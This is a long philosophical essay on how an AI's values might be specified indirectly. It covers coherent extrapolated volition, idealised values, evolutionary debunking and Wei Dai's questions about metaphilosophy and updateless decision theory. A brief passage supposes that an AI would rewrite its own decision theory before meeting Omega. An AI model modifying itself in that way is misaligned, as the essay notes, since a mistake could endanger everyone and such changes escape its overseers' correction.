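They would also be more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Finally, people would have "grown up farther together". People change their minds partly by talking to each other, so the AI shouldn't predict what each would come to want alone.

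The AI would act only where these wishes cohere. Yudkowsky describes three things that could weaken a wish's force. A wish has "spread" if the AI can't predict it, for example because it depends on chance. It has "muddle" if the person contradicts himself, like someone who would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Its "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he is now. In judging coherence, the AI might give more weight to a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people than to a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

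Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the AI found people's wishes too unpredictable or contradictory, it would leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut down.

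These rules were not fully settled. Two days after writing the first version, Yudkowsky decided that the rules on coherence belonged mainly to a description of a pleasant future society and might not be part of the AI's starting instructions. He worried that a system that always looked for compromise could never get rid of its own rule of compromise. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary on a website he wrote for, lists three conditions: people would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it did while considering all the arguments, and have perfect self-knowledge with better self-control. The list omits growing up together, although people may well come to want different things in company than alone.

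### Keeping the makers' ethics out

Yudkowsky's reason for this approach was that programmers have no special moral authority and are probably wrong about something important. People once thought slavery was normal, and later generations may be as horrified by something we accept as we are by slavery. If the ancient Greeks had built a powerful AI with their own values, Arbital suggests, they would have filled the future with glorious deaths in combat. A list of ten moral principles would also omit any value its writers forgot. For example, a list that protects people from harm might omit liberty.

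Yudkowsky tested the idea by imagining that members of al-Qaeda were about to build such an AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt liberal values would be useless, but one could advise them to build a system that works out what they and everyone else would want if they knew more. They would give an American atheist the same advice, because they couldn't persuade him to follow the Qur'an. Yudkowsky concluded that he should follow this advice himself.

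The scheme is also supposed to work whichever metaethical theory is true. If some moral argument would convince anyone who listened with an open mind, people who knew more and thought longer would accept it, and the AI would act on it. Yudkowsky considered such an argument unlikely but said he had allowed for it. This should reassure realists who think reflection leads to moral facts, but the scheme offers nothing to realists who think everybody could reflect perfectly and still be wrong.

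Arbital compares people who disagree about ethics to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program his own figure into a machine or accept the average, but both might accept a machine programmed to weigh the evidence and favor simple theories. The comparison is useful, but scientists already agree fairly well on how experiments count, while people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about how to settle the question. For example, a religious believer who expects that enough philosophy would destroy her faith may see that as a reason to leave philosophy out of the procedure.

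The makers still have to make some moral choices when they decide whose wishes to include. Arbital's answer is all living humans, mainly because people in today's politics could agree on such a simple rule. The dead and other animals would get no say of their own, though the AI could protect them if enough living people would want it to, and a minority that cared strongly might be enough. This is a practical way to avoid a fight, but it makes the fate of animals such as chickens depend on how much humans would care about them on reflection.

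The AI also needs a rule for combining people's wishes. In a moral parliament like the one Bostrom and Ord suggested, the outcome depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Suppose the fallback is to pick one person at random and do whatever she wants. Suppose also that 1% of people want everyone else to suffer, and that this would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If a good future is worth 1 and an empty one 0, the fallback is worth

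0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to everyone else. They would do better to give the 1% the entire future in exchange for a promise not to hurt anyone. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection, and Yudkowsky agreed in a note added in 2023 that it rules out the random fallback.

Someone then has to decide whether to check the result. Without a check, a design mistake could ruin everything. But a person from 1800 shown the year 2000 might have vetoed it because of interracial marriage. Yudkowsky considered appointing a broad-minded "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests another safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish even on reflection. If the project's supporters would, on reflection, reject the outcome, the AI would try again without the parts of people that would use unchecked power with no regard for others.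 If the supporters would reject the second outcome too, the AI would stop. Either safeguard may be sensible, but both give a few people's values a veto over everyone else's.

### What "right" would name

In a series of online essays in 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a theory of what moral words mean, in which "right" names a very large computation, roughly the one human minds carry out when they work out what to do. It includes happiness, fairness, freedom and much else, along with the ways arguments change people's minds. People can run parts of this computation by thinking, though nobody can write it down.

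Yudkowsky imagined aliens who care only about sorting pebbles into heaps and approve of a heap exactly when it has a prime number of pebbles. They fight wars over which heaps are correct. On his view, they do not disagree with us about what is right, because their word "right" refers to a different computation. He also held that killing would not become right if everyone took a pill that made them want to kill. "Right" refers to the computation that we have now, and by that computation both the killing and taking the pill are wrong.

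This gives moral claims definite truth values, as realists want, without requiring that any argument could persuade every possible mind. But it assumes that there is one computation for "right" to name. Wei Dai objected that a typical human's morality might not cohere when extrapolated. "Right" would then name nothing on Yudkowsky's theory, and Dai thinks the word should still mean something in that case.

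Suppose Ines, who changed her mind about the two careless drivers, would end up blaming them equally if she thought about luck first, and unequally if she thought about the dead child first. Suppose also that neither order is a mistake by her own standards. Then her moral computation has no single output on this question. Yet it still seems meaningful for her to ask whether it is right to punish the second driver more.

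A defender could answer that a word can seem meaningful and name nothing, since chemists understood each other when they discussed phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. But chemists could drop the subject, and a judge with two drivers to sentence still has to ask what to do. A better answer is that "right" might name something on most questions and nothing on a few, as "heap" clearly applies to a million grains and not to one. Dai himself accepted that the general approach might still work if someone found better definitions of extrapolation and coherence.

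### Other ways to point at the answer

Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity, which means specifying a process that finds the right values instead of specifying the values themselves. In 2012 Paul Christiano, an American AI researcher, described one such process in nearly mathematical terms. The AI's designers would record a great deal about how one person's brain responds to what it perceives, and use a preference for simple explanations, much like Solomonoff's, to define a mathematical model of that brain. They would then describe a simulated room in which the modelled person has an unlimited computer and as much time as she likes, and define the AI's goal as whatever goal she eventually writes down.

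Nobody would have to run the simulation, because the AI would act on its best guess about the result, as a mathematician can bet on a theorem before anyone proves it. Christiano replaced Yudkowsky's "more the people we wished we were" with something close to a definition. But the AI's makers would still have to pick the person, the room and the measure of simplicity. They would also have to hope that someone who thinks for a million years, perhaps with only copies of herself to talk to, stays sane and remembers why she started.

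In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared Yudkowsky's proposal with telling an AI to do what is morally right and letting it find out what that is. If there are moral facts, the AI might discover and act on them even where people on reflection would not. But it might also conclude that morality requires replacing humanity with something happier. If there are no moral facts, the instruction refers to nothing. Bostrom therefore considered having the AI do what people would want on reflection, as long as that was morally permissible. This compromise still depends on what "permissible" refers to. He added that the AI's makers would have to choose its decision theory and prior, so specifying values indirectly does not settle the questions about rationality.

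Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, list further targets of this kind, such as the values that the evidence best supports, or those that a perfectly virtuous person would promote. They point out that researchers have well-developed ways of measuring what people prefer and hardly any of measuring what is good, but that it is far from obvious that an AI should do what people prefer.

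### Which improved self?

The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith had long thought that idealised values were his best guess at what makes things valuable. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he explains why he came to doubt this. People have a tangle of desires, habits and principles, and different ways of improving a person would untangle them differently. If idealised values are the standard, whatever results from a procedure is what the person values, so we can't reject the procedure on the grounds that it changes her values.

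Carlsmith imagines a version of himself that knows everything, and so needs a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. The machines probably aren't conscious, and galaxy Joe can't explain their appeal to anyone with a human brain, but he insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have seen something wonderful that Carlsmith is missing, or he may have turned into an alien with a human past.

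In a more ordinary case, an altruist learns that reading a novel would turn her into an egoist, though it contains no false statements or bad logic. She now considers it brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes. Under a procedure for reflection that includes the novel, she is an egoist at heart, even if she might have remained an altruist without it.

Even if the reflection procedure included everything, so that a person was fully informed, the order in which she read, traveled and met people could still change the values she ended up with. Carlsmith adds that if facts about the world can't settle what she should want for its own sake, more of the same facts won't either. When her sympathy for strangers conflicts with her loyalty to friends, she could know exactly what each choice would involve and still have to choose between them.

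We could let a person choose her own procedure for reflection, using her present standards of what makes reflection good. But those standards may conflict, and she might be wrong about them. If her favourite method told her to give up something she loves, she could reasonably doubt the method. Some people would choose to protect their current beliefs from any further evidence, and most of us would think they had chosen badly.

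The remaining option, letting her improved self choose the procedure, is circular, like telling a divided committee to pick its voting system using the best voting system. Someone who has been brainwashed may sincerely approve of the brainwashing, so her improved self's approval of the procedure that produced it proves very little. Adding more checks doesn't end the problem. If ten copies of her think for a thousand years and ten more check every step, someone can always ask why not a hundred copies, or a million years.

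Carlsmith concludes that people must at some point decide what to value, without treating the decision as a prediction of what someone wiser would say. They can still consult idealised versions of themselves as advisers. One of Carlsmith's friends was upset by the thought that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to ignore that self. This reassures the friend, but it gives an AI's developers no way to specify which advisers the AI should trust.

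### Evolution and the starting values

Debunking arguments raise doubts about the values that go into these procedures. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. Dale and Saad consider arguments that evolution has acted like the pill. On these arguments, natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and we have no reason to expect that true moral beliefs did this better than useful false ones.

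Some of these arguments have narrow targets, such as Singer's about killing at close range and others about retribution, selfishness or the belief that humans matter more than animals. In 2006 the American philosopher Sharon Street made the much broader argument that if moral facts are independent of our attitudes, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for evolution to have led us to them. She concluded that moral facts depend on our attitudes. On that view, evolution could not have made us wrong about all moral facts at once, because it gave us the attitudes they depend on.

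Dale and Saad show that defenders of idealised values are only partly safe from debunking. Suppose a man believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would drop that belief if he understood how it evolved. If the right values for him are those he would hold with full information, then learning how the belief evolved gives him evidence that it is false, even though no moral fact exists apart from his attitudes.

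It is much less clear which beliefs people should drop. Someone who learns that she supports a cause only to impress a friend may stop supporting it, but a mother who learns that her love for her child evolved because it helped spread her genes will probably keep loving the child. Both have learned where a value came from, and neither has made a factual mistake. An AI that extrapolates people's values has to predict such reactions. If the reactions depend on how the AI presents the evidence, it also needs to know which presentation is fair.

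Debunking arguments can also affect the design of the procedure. Dale and Saad imagine that people refuse to count the wishes of digital minds because of a bias that reflects which opportunities for cooperation our ancestors had, rather than how much such minds matter. Evidence that the bias arose in this way would be a reason to include them. But the ideas of fairness we would use to choose a way of combining everyone's wishes may also have evolved because they helped people cooperate. An argument that discredited all our values would discredit our choice of procedure too. Philosophers dispute whether any debunking argument works, and some reply that the same reasoning would undermine too many of our other beliefs. Still, even a doubtful argument can give people reason to be less sure of their values.

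### Replies, and what is left to choose

Defenders can hope that the choice of reflection procedure won't matter much, because anyone who learns enough and avoids obvious errors may end up with roughly the same values, whatever order they do it in. Nobody can check this, because nobody has reflected for a thousand years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers saw cases affected their judgments. This counts against the hope a little, though those philosophers had spent only minutes on the cases.

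The procedures could also disagree about a great deal and still be useful. Carlsmith points out that hardly any plausible improved version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that these would be mistakes. Similarly, some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. This is a good reply for the questions on which the improved selves agree. An AI that acted only on those shared answers would avoid many disasters, which is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind when he asked it to listen carefully for "no".

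Arbital goes further and blames failures of coherence on the definition. Some people prefer onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent set of preferences fits these choices, but a friend could still help one of these people by bringing her a pizza. Arbital concludes that if a theory of extrapolation implies that nobody can help her, the theory is at fault and should be replaced. That seems right, but its makers would then be judging the theory by whether its results look like help, and so by the values they already have. Arbital also warns against trying a dozen definitions in turn, because the first to pass every test might be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

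One might still argue for betting that all good procedures lead to the same values. If they do, we lose a lot by not following one, and if they don't, no outcome is better than any other, so we lose nothing by following one. This argument persuades people who have few firm convictions. But someone who already cares deeply about preventing suffering has something to lose, because following a procedure she had no special reason to trust could lead her to stop caring about it.

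Yudkowsky recognized in 2004 that the makers' choice might be permanent. He also wrote that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He accepted that different starting definitions could lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard, and said he wouldn't mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. But "nice" is a value judgment, and he needed it because the procedures themselves provided no way to choose between them.

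So these schemes move the open question into the choice of procedure. This helps when all reasonable procedures give the same answer, because the makers don't have to work it out themselves. When reasonable procedures give different answers, choosing one amounts to choosing the values. For example, the foundation director might come to care about chickens after a week inside a factory farm, and stop caring after a week of reading about chickens' brains. If she did both, her view might depend on which came last, so someone has to choose the order before anyone can calculate what she would want on reflection.

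## Why can humans do philosophy at all? Wei Dai's questions of 2010

Choosing that order takes philosophical judgment, and so does choosing a prior or a decision rule for a machine. In his 2010 online essay *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Wei Dai asked how people come to have such judgment. He was writing for people who hoped to build what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a very powerful AI that is safe and does good. Dai thought they would have to solve either metaphilosophy, which for him includes how to program an AI to do philosophy, or most of the open problems in philosophy. He expected them to have only decades to do it. He wasn't optimistic, but metaphilosophy seemed slightly easier to him, or at least people had put less effort into it.

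One reader thought the job would need a great deal of neuroscience, psychology and linguistics. Dai answered that people might wrongly have said the same about decision theory before von Neumann and Morgenstern.

### An ability with no obvious use

Dai starts by claiming that people have made real progress in philosophy. His example is the theory of rational choice, from the first studies of gambles to Bayes' rule, expected utility and the universal prior. Most recently, in his view, people found that Bayes' rule and the universal prior are probably wrong or incomplete.

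This surprises him for two reasons. Evolution can't plan ahead, and it is hard to see how skill at philosophy would have helped foragers or early farmers survive and have children. It also seems possible to be highly intelligent without that skill. One example would be a machine that starts from the universal prior, learns by Bayes' rule and always picks the act with the highest expected utility. It might beat people at engineering and business, but Dai thinks it could never realise that its prior was wrong, or that in some situations it shouldn't update.

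Wei Dai offers three possible explanations. Perhaps nearly all possible minds can do philosophy, and the machine is a rare exception. Perhaps evolution produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or perhaps the ability is rare and humans were lucky. He says he doesn't know how to tell which is right. If nearly all minds have the ability, a new AI will probably have it too, but if humans were lucky, the AI's designers will have to understand the ability and build it in.

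### A box that answers uncomputable questions

Dai's first example of an error the machine can't detect is in its prior. Suppose somebody finds a box that reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, because someone could then write a program that gets the prediction about itself and does the opposite. The universal prior gives weight only to worlds that a program could produce, so the machine assigns zero probability to a world containing such a box.

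Maya, a mathematician, thinks there is about one chance in a trillion (2⁻⁴⁰) that the box works, and that otherwise it is guessing. She gives it 60 hard cases, works out the answers herself and finds that the box got them all right. A guessing box would do that with probability 2⁻⁶⁰, so by Bayes' rule the odds are now about 2²⁰, or a million to one, that the box works. The machine starts with a probability of zero that the box works, and no amount of evidence can raise it.

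Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the machine would still predict the box's answers as well as Maya does. If her brain is a physical system that a computer could simulate, then some program reproduces her forecasts, and the universal prior includes it. If that program is k bits long, the machine gives the actual sequence of answers at least 2⁻ᵏ times the probability that Maya gives it. The shortfall may be large, but it doesn't grow with the number of answers, so over a long enough series the machine's forecasts are on average no worse than hers. A commenter who had been defending the example withdrew after thinking about this for two days.

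The machine can also assign some probability to a device very like the box. A device that gives the right answer whenever there is a proof shorter than some astronomical length is computable, so it has some weight in the prior. Nobody in our universe would have time to tell it apart from the real box.

Dai answered with a game in which good forecasts lead to bad bets. A player bets on each digit in a long series of ones and zeros. Zeros are extremely rare, but a correct bet on zero pays so much that even a tiny chance of a zero justifies the bet. The zeros come at rounds BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, where BB(n), the "busy beaver" function, is roughly the largest number that any program of size n can produce before it stops. This function grows faster than any function a program can calculate.

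Suppose a zero has just come up at round BB(2ⁿ). A very short program fits everything so far and predicts another zero at twice that number. The machine gives this program enough weight to place the bet, and it loses. Someone who has recognised the pattern doesn't bet, because she knows the next zero is vastly further away. Neither can calculate when the real zeros will come, so both miss them, but the machine also keeps losing money forever by betting on zeros that don't come.

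A commenter objected that the human has an unfair advantage because she already knows about busy beavers. Dai replied, convincingly, that the usual defence of the universal prior already covers rivals with inside knowledge. It holds that the prior does as well in the long run as any computable rival, provided the world is computable. Other commenters had extended that claim to uncomputable worlds, and the game is a counterexample to the extended claim. Yudkowsky accepted that a mind that reasons in logic about an uncomputable world might make better decisions, though not better predictions of what it will see.

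We could try to repair the prior by assigning weights to statements in a rich logical language instead of to programs. Dai thinks the same problem would return. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no such language can define truth for all its own sentences. A box that reports whether any given sentence in the language is true therefore can't be described in that language, so the prior again gives it a probability of zero. Maya would think such a box very unlikely, but not impossible.

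Perhaps Maya is wrong, as one commenter suggested. Another pointed out that every language has this gap, so it is no reason to prefer one to another. That seems right, but it doesn't explain what Maya is doing. The machine may contain a perfect simulation of her and predict that she will say "this box works" without agreeing with her. So Dai's example shows that people take seriously some possibilities that our best formal account of learning rules out, but it doesn't show that the machine would forecast badly. Nobody in the discussion had a formal account that allows all those possibilities.

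### Paying after the coin has landed

The second error concerns updating. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote on the same website, described the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, who is completely honest and can predict what anyone would do, tells you that he has just tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so he is asking you for $100. If it had come up heads, he would have given you $10,000, but only if he had predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this game, and you will never meet Omega again.

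Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. But now you know that the coin landed tails, so paying just costs you $100. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 unless you paid. Nesov's question is whether you should pay without one.

Bayes' rule gives the right belief about the coin, since nobody disputes that it landed tails. The question is whether to choose an act by its expected value after learning this. The Dutch book argument for updating doesn't settle the question, because a bookmaker pays according to how the coin lands, while Omega pays according to what you would have done if it had landed the other way.

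One commenter argued for paying because, if Omega had instead said "I would have given you $10,000, but I could see that you'd have refused to pay", you would certainly have wished you were the sort of person who pays. To be that sort of person, you have to pay when asked. Another commenter offered a more ordinary case. A company is selling 100 tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. When only two are left, your neighbour Bob buys one for you while you are out, and it loses. Most people would probably pay him back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you also have a reason to pay Bob that doesn't apply to Omega, because you will go on living next door to him.

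In a symmetrical version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay always end up $9,900 richer, and people who refuse always get nothing, so the refusers can't blame bad luck. Someone who cares only about what actually happens could still object that her $100 would win a prize only in a world that doesn't exist.

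### Choosing the policy and not the act

Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay Omega once he has asked. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page, points out that followers of either theory would have agreed to pay if asked beforehand. An AI built on one of these theories would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself before it met Omega, and a mistake in the rewriting could endanger everyone.

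Dai had proposed an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He describes the agent as a program that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent in one or more places. Omega's prediction is one of those places, because Omega has to work out what the agent's program would return. The agent considers how the whole world would go if its program returned each possible output for this input, and never sets the probability of any world to zero.

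Suppose the agent has $100 when it meets Omega. If its program returns "pay", it ends up with $0 in the tails world and $10,100 in the heads world, an average of $5,050. If it returns "refuse", it has $100 in both. So it pays, even after seeing tails. It one-boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

In ordinary cases the theory gives the same results as Bayes' rule. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time. Before each draw the agent states the chance of red and scores points for accuracy. The plan with the best average score is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so after one red ball the agent says 4/9. Updating is good policy as long as nothing depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that didn't arise.

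Dai later revised the theory so that the agent chooses a complete plan, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states this version formally. A plan f assigns an output to every possible input, and its expected utility is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over possible histories of the world, M(f, E) is how likely history E is if the agent follows f, and U(E) is how good that history is. The agent finds the best plan before it receives any input, then looks up what the plan prescribes. To see why this helps, suppose two copies of an agent, labelled 1 and 2, can't communicate and win a prize only if they open different doors. A plan can send copy 1 to the left door and copy 2 to the right.

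The theory needs a starting point from which to judge plans, and *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the two 0.5s in Nesov's sum come from. Another commenter on Nesov's case imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the chance of meeting No-mega rather than Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. The argument for paying depends on ignoring the fact that the coin came up tails, so an agent who accepts it can't dismiss No-mega just because Omega is the one who turned up. An updateless agent therefore relies on its prior even more than other agents do, because it never updates that prior on evidence.

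Many philosophers would give Gibbard and Harper's answer, that Omega just rewards irrational people. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of a close relative of Dai's theory, Wolfgang Schwarz describes it as standard lore that people sometimes do better by being irrational. In his example, Stormy knows about Donald's indiscretion and could blackmail him. If Donald exposed the blackmail, both would suffer, and he would lose more than by paying her, so she expects him to pay. If he were known to be irrational enough to expose it anyway, she would leave him alone. On the usual view, this gives Donald a reason to want a reputation for irrationality, but it doesn't make exposing the blackmail rational. *Functional Decision Theory*, an essay hostile to the theory it is named after, says that you could count the academic decision theorists who accept that theory on one hand.

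A third view is that paying Omega is sensible but has little to do with decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes paying as cooperating with your past self, who would have wanted you to pay, and reaches the same recommendations as Dai. This makes paying easier to accept, since people often keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off. But it also makes paying look like something a person might or might not value, whereas Dai had used the case as an example of an error about rationality.

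### Is rationality less human than morality?

In 2010 Dai thought that if the universal prior and Bayesian updating are wrong, they are wrong for everyone. He considered a machine that fails to detect this defective, like a calculator that gives 2 + 2 = 5. In ethics, he found it hard to improve on Yudkowsky's view that "morality" names a huge computation particular to human minds. Yet both subjects are about what one ought to do, and arguments about either would have equally little effect on the machine. Dai asked why one subject would be universal and the other particular to humans, and how we could check that this difference is real.

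One commenter doubted that rationality is universal. It looks universal because we can imagine a machine that cares only about making paperclips and still listens to an argument for one-boxing, since one-boxing gets it more paperclips. But if a machine loses money betting on busy beaver numbers, perhaps making money isn't its goal. Another commenter replied that a difference in goals can excuse the machine's choices but not its beliefs. If it loses because it expected the wrong digits, it has made a mistake whatever it wants.

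The reply is convincing for a single digit that the machine could have worked out, but less so for priors, because two people can start with different priors and both reason correctly from them. Dai was unsure. In the comments he said he leaned towards thinking that choosing a prior is more like choosing what to value than choosing a decision theory. If so, one of his two main examples of an objective error may belong on the morality side. But he also said he sometimes suspected that there is an objective morality and we are "just too stupid or philosophically incompetent" to find it.

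By 2014 Dai had turned this uncertainty into a list, *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. The fourth and fifth alternatives match the picture in his earlier essay, in which there are facts about rationality but none about what to value. In academic terms, he calls the first two realist, the third relativist, the fourth subjectivist and the fifth moral anti-realist. The sixth, which he calls normative anti-realist, has no facts about rationality either. In the third but not the fourth, he says, someone can reflect until her values are stable and still have done it wrongly, ending up with the wrong values for her.

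Dai placed Yudkowsky at the third alternative, or perhaps the fourth, and Yudkowsky agreed. Yudkowsky thought people already knew enough to reject the idea that some fact would motivate every possible mind that learned it. He also wanted to ground every claim about what is better in somebody's values, "since the laws of physics contain no little < or > signs". Taken literally, that would include claims that one decision theory is better than another, and the difference between rationality and morality would largely disappear.

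Dai also wondered, much as Street had, how evolution could have given people access to normative facts, if there are any. A commenter answered that evolution did this the same way it gave them access to physical facts, but proponents of the debunking arguments dispute exactly that claim.

*How does one tell apart results in ethics and decision theory?* (2025) questions whether we can separate the two subjects. Dai had set aside morality in the sense of cooperation and compromise, so his list covered only what to value. The post describes two hypothetical AIs that decide, for different reasons, not to occupy many star systems. One of them reaches that decision by reasoning about trade with agents it can predict but never contact. Someone who saw only their shared rule couldn't tell whether it came from an AI's values or its decision theory.

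### By-products, debates and blind spots

Several readers of *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* saw nothing to explain, because they didn't think philosophy had been effective. They objected that philosophers agree about almost none of what Dai counted as achievements. He replied that philosophers almost all agreed on Bayes' rule and expected utility. Readers who knew professional philosophers disputed this, and one guessed that 80% of philosophers had never come across either idea. A graduate student in philosophy partly agreed with Dai, saying that few people who study knowledge reject degrees of belief, though many doubt that the concept will help with the questions they care about.

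Dai also accepted the usual defence that philosophy's successes end up in other disciplines. His own example shows how hard it is to measure philosophy's progress. It comes from the most mathematical part of philosophy, where the latest step is the discovery that two earlier steps were probably mistaken. That discovery is progress if it is right, but people who think Omega merely rewards irrationality would not count it as progress.

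One commenter parodied the essay's opening by replacing "philosophy" with "astronomy". The commenter asked how evolution could have known that we would need to see galaxies, and why we aren't more like webcams, which are sensitive but can't make out distant stars. The answer is presumably that eyes good enough to spot a predator at dusk can also see stars. The parody makes Dai's second explanation, that the ability to do philosophy is a side effect, look almost obvious. But astronomers can check a telescope by pointing it at a distant hill and then walking there, and philosophers have no similar way to check their methods.

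Another suggestion from readers was that the ability might be a side effect of arguing. Evolution may have favoured people who could tell stories, win political disputes and resist manipulation, and such people should be able to do philosophy, though not very well. If so, there is reason to worry about the results, because a skill that evolved for persuasion might leave people poor at telling good arguments from merely persuasive ones.

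On another view, the ability comes from a general habit of looking for simple patterns, which a 2018 comment applies to our own choices. People notice that they usually like chocolate, and more generally that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they usually prefer A to C. We call the most general patterns of this kind philosophy. A creature that made decisions differently would have the same skill but would arrive at different principles. This is nearly the reverse of Dai's intuition in 2010, since the skill would be universal and the theory of rationality particular to humans.

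Another comment appeals to child development. Babies have to learn that objects still exist when out of sight, so the brain must already have tools for revising its basic picture of the world, and adults may use the same tools on probability and value. This would explain why people can change their basic concepts when Dai's machine can't, but not why the changes should be improvements.

Perhaps we can do philosophy only where we can see our mistakes. One commenter pointed out that a machine that two-boxes and defects against its own copies might never notice anything wrong. If humans had such a blind spot, we would never notice it either. So we can't conclude that we are good at finding errors just because we have found some.

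Dai accepted this but thought there was a reasonable chance that humans have no such blind spots. He suggested that we seem to have fewer than we would expect from evolution, and that a single general ability, given enough intelligence, might be enough to overcome them all. It is hard to see what evidence could support the first claim, since blind spots that we could count wouldn't be of the relevant kind. Another commenter suggested that people instead use many unrelated rules of thumb, which rarely all fail on the same question. But when the rules conflict, people need some way to decide which to trust, and that may be the ability Dai wanted to explain.

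Some blind spots are easier to study because only certain groups have them. One commenter mentioned devout Catholics who believed that they would go to hell for even considering whether God exists. People outside the group can see how this belief discourages its holders from questioning it, but there is no outsider to ask about a blind spot that all humans share.

### Seven new problems

When Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, it seemed to solve several problems at once, but he already listed two large gaps. The agent needs a way to handle uncertainty about mathematics, because it has to guess what its own program implies, and somebody has to translate human wishes about the physical world into preferences about programs. By 2023 he was arguing that his proposal had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than anyone had realised, and he wasn't sure the proposal was even on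 the right track.

Dai listed seven problems, one of which concerns values that refer to oneself. Suppose a machine will copy you tonight, and one of the two people will get a holiday. Today you may not mind which one gets it, but tomorrow each will want it for himself. Updateless decision theory assumes that agents have no values of this kind, but humans seem to have them. A related problem is how to reason about which observer you are. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there will be one copy of you or two, and you wake up as one of them. Some people put the chance that there are two at 1/2 and others at 2/3. On the updateless view, this disagreement is a difference in how much they care about each copy. Dai asks whether that is correct and where such preferences would come from.

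Other problems arise when agents deal with each other. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and whoever throws away the steering wheel first forces the other to swerve. Agents who can predict each other have a reason to commit before thinking about what the other will do, and if both do, they crash. Dai sees no clear way for an updateless agent to avoid such races to commit, and he finds game theory generally more confusing for updateless agents than for causal ones.

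Updateless agents can also do worse than their rivals. Suppose people meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector gets 5 from a cooperator, who gets nothing. If 90% of people are updateless and cooperate because most of the others reason as they do, they average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The 10% who follow causal decision theory defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The argument that one-boxers end up richer now counts against the updateless agents. Defenders can reply that anyone does well if others wrongly believe he reasons as they do, and that if all the updateless agents defected, they would average only 1. Both replies are correct, but neither gives a causal agent in this population a reason to become updateless.

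The last two problems concern how the theory handles "if" questions. An updateless agent asks what would happen if its program returned a given output. The program can return only one output, so asking about any other supposes something mathematically impossible, like 7 being even, and there is no agreed way to answer such questions. The theory also assumes that the agent can read its own program. Humans can't, so it is unclear how they should judge whether their choice is correlated with someone else's.

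As far as Dai knew in 2023, nobody had definitively solved any of these problems. A researcher working on a different mathematical theory of agents replied that they weren't wide open, because solutions to all of them would follow from two unfinished pieces of that theory. The researcher then retracted some of these claims while explaining them. Dai remained sceptical because, in his experience, whenever a philosophical problem seemed close to a final solution, new problems showed that the solution was still far away. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory and turned to metaphilosophy.

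## Attempts to describe philosophy as a procedure, 2018–2019

Anyone who wants a machine to do philosophy needs a description of how people do it. In 2010, Wei Dai mostly asked where the ability to do philosophy comes from. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he tried to describe the activity itself. He offered several overlapping descriptions as ways of looking at it, not as rival theories.

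### Questions without a method

Dai starts from the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions, or with questions they have no established method for answering. For example, people have no established method for working out whether insects matter morally, as engineers do for calculating how much weight a bridge can carry.

Dai compares such questions to distributional shift, in which a learner faces situations unlike those in its training. For example, a program trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label a toaster "cat". People sometimes notice that a case is unlike anything they have dealt with before, and feel confused instead of applying an old habit. He thinks they can then use philosophical reasoning to extend what they know in a principled way, while machine-learning systems extrapolate more or less at random.

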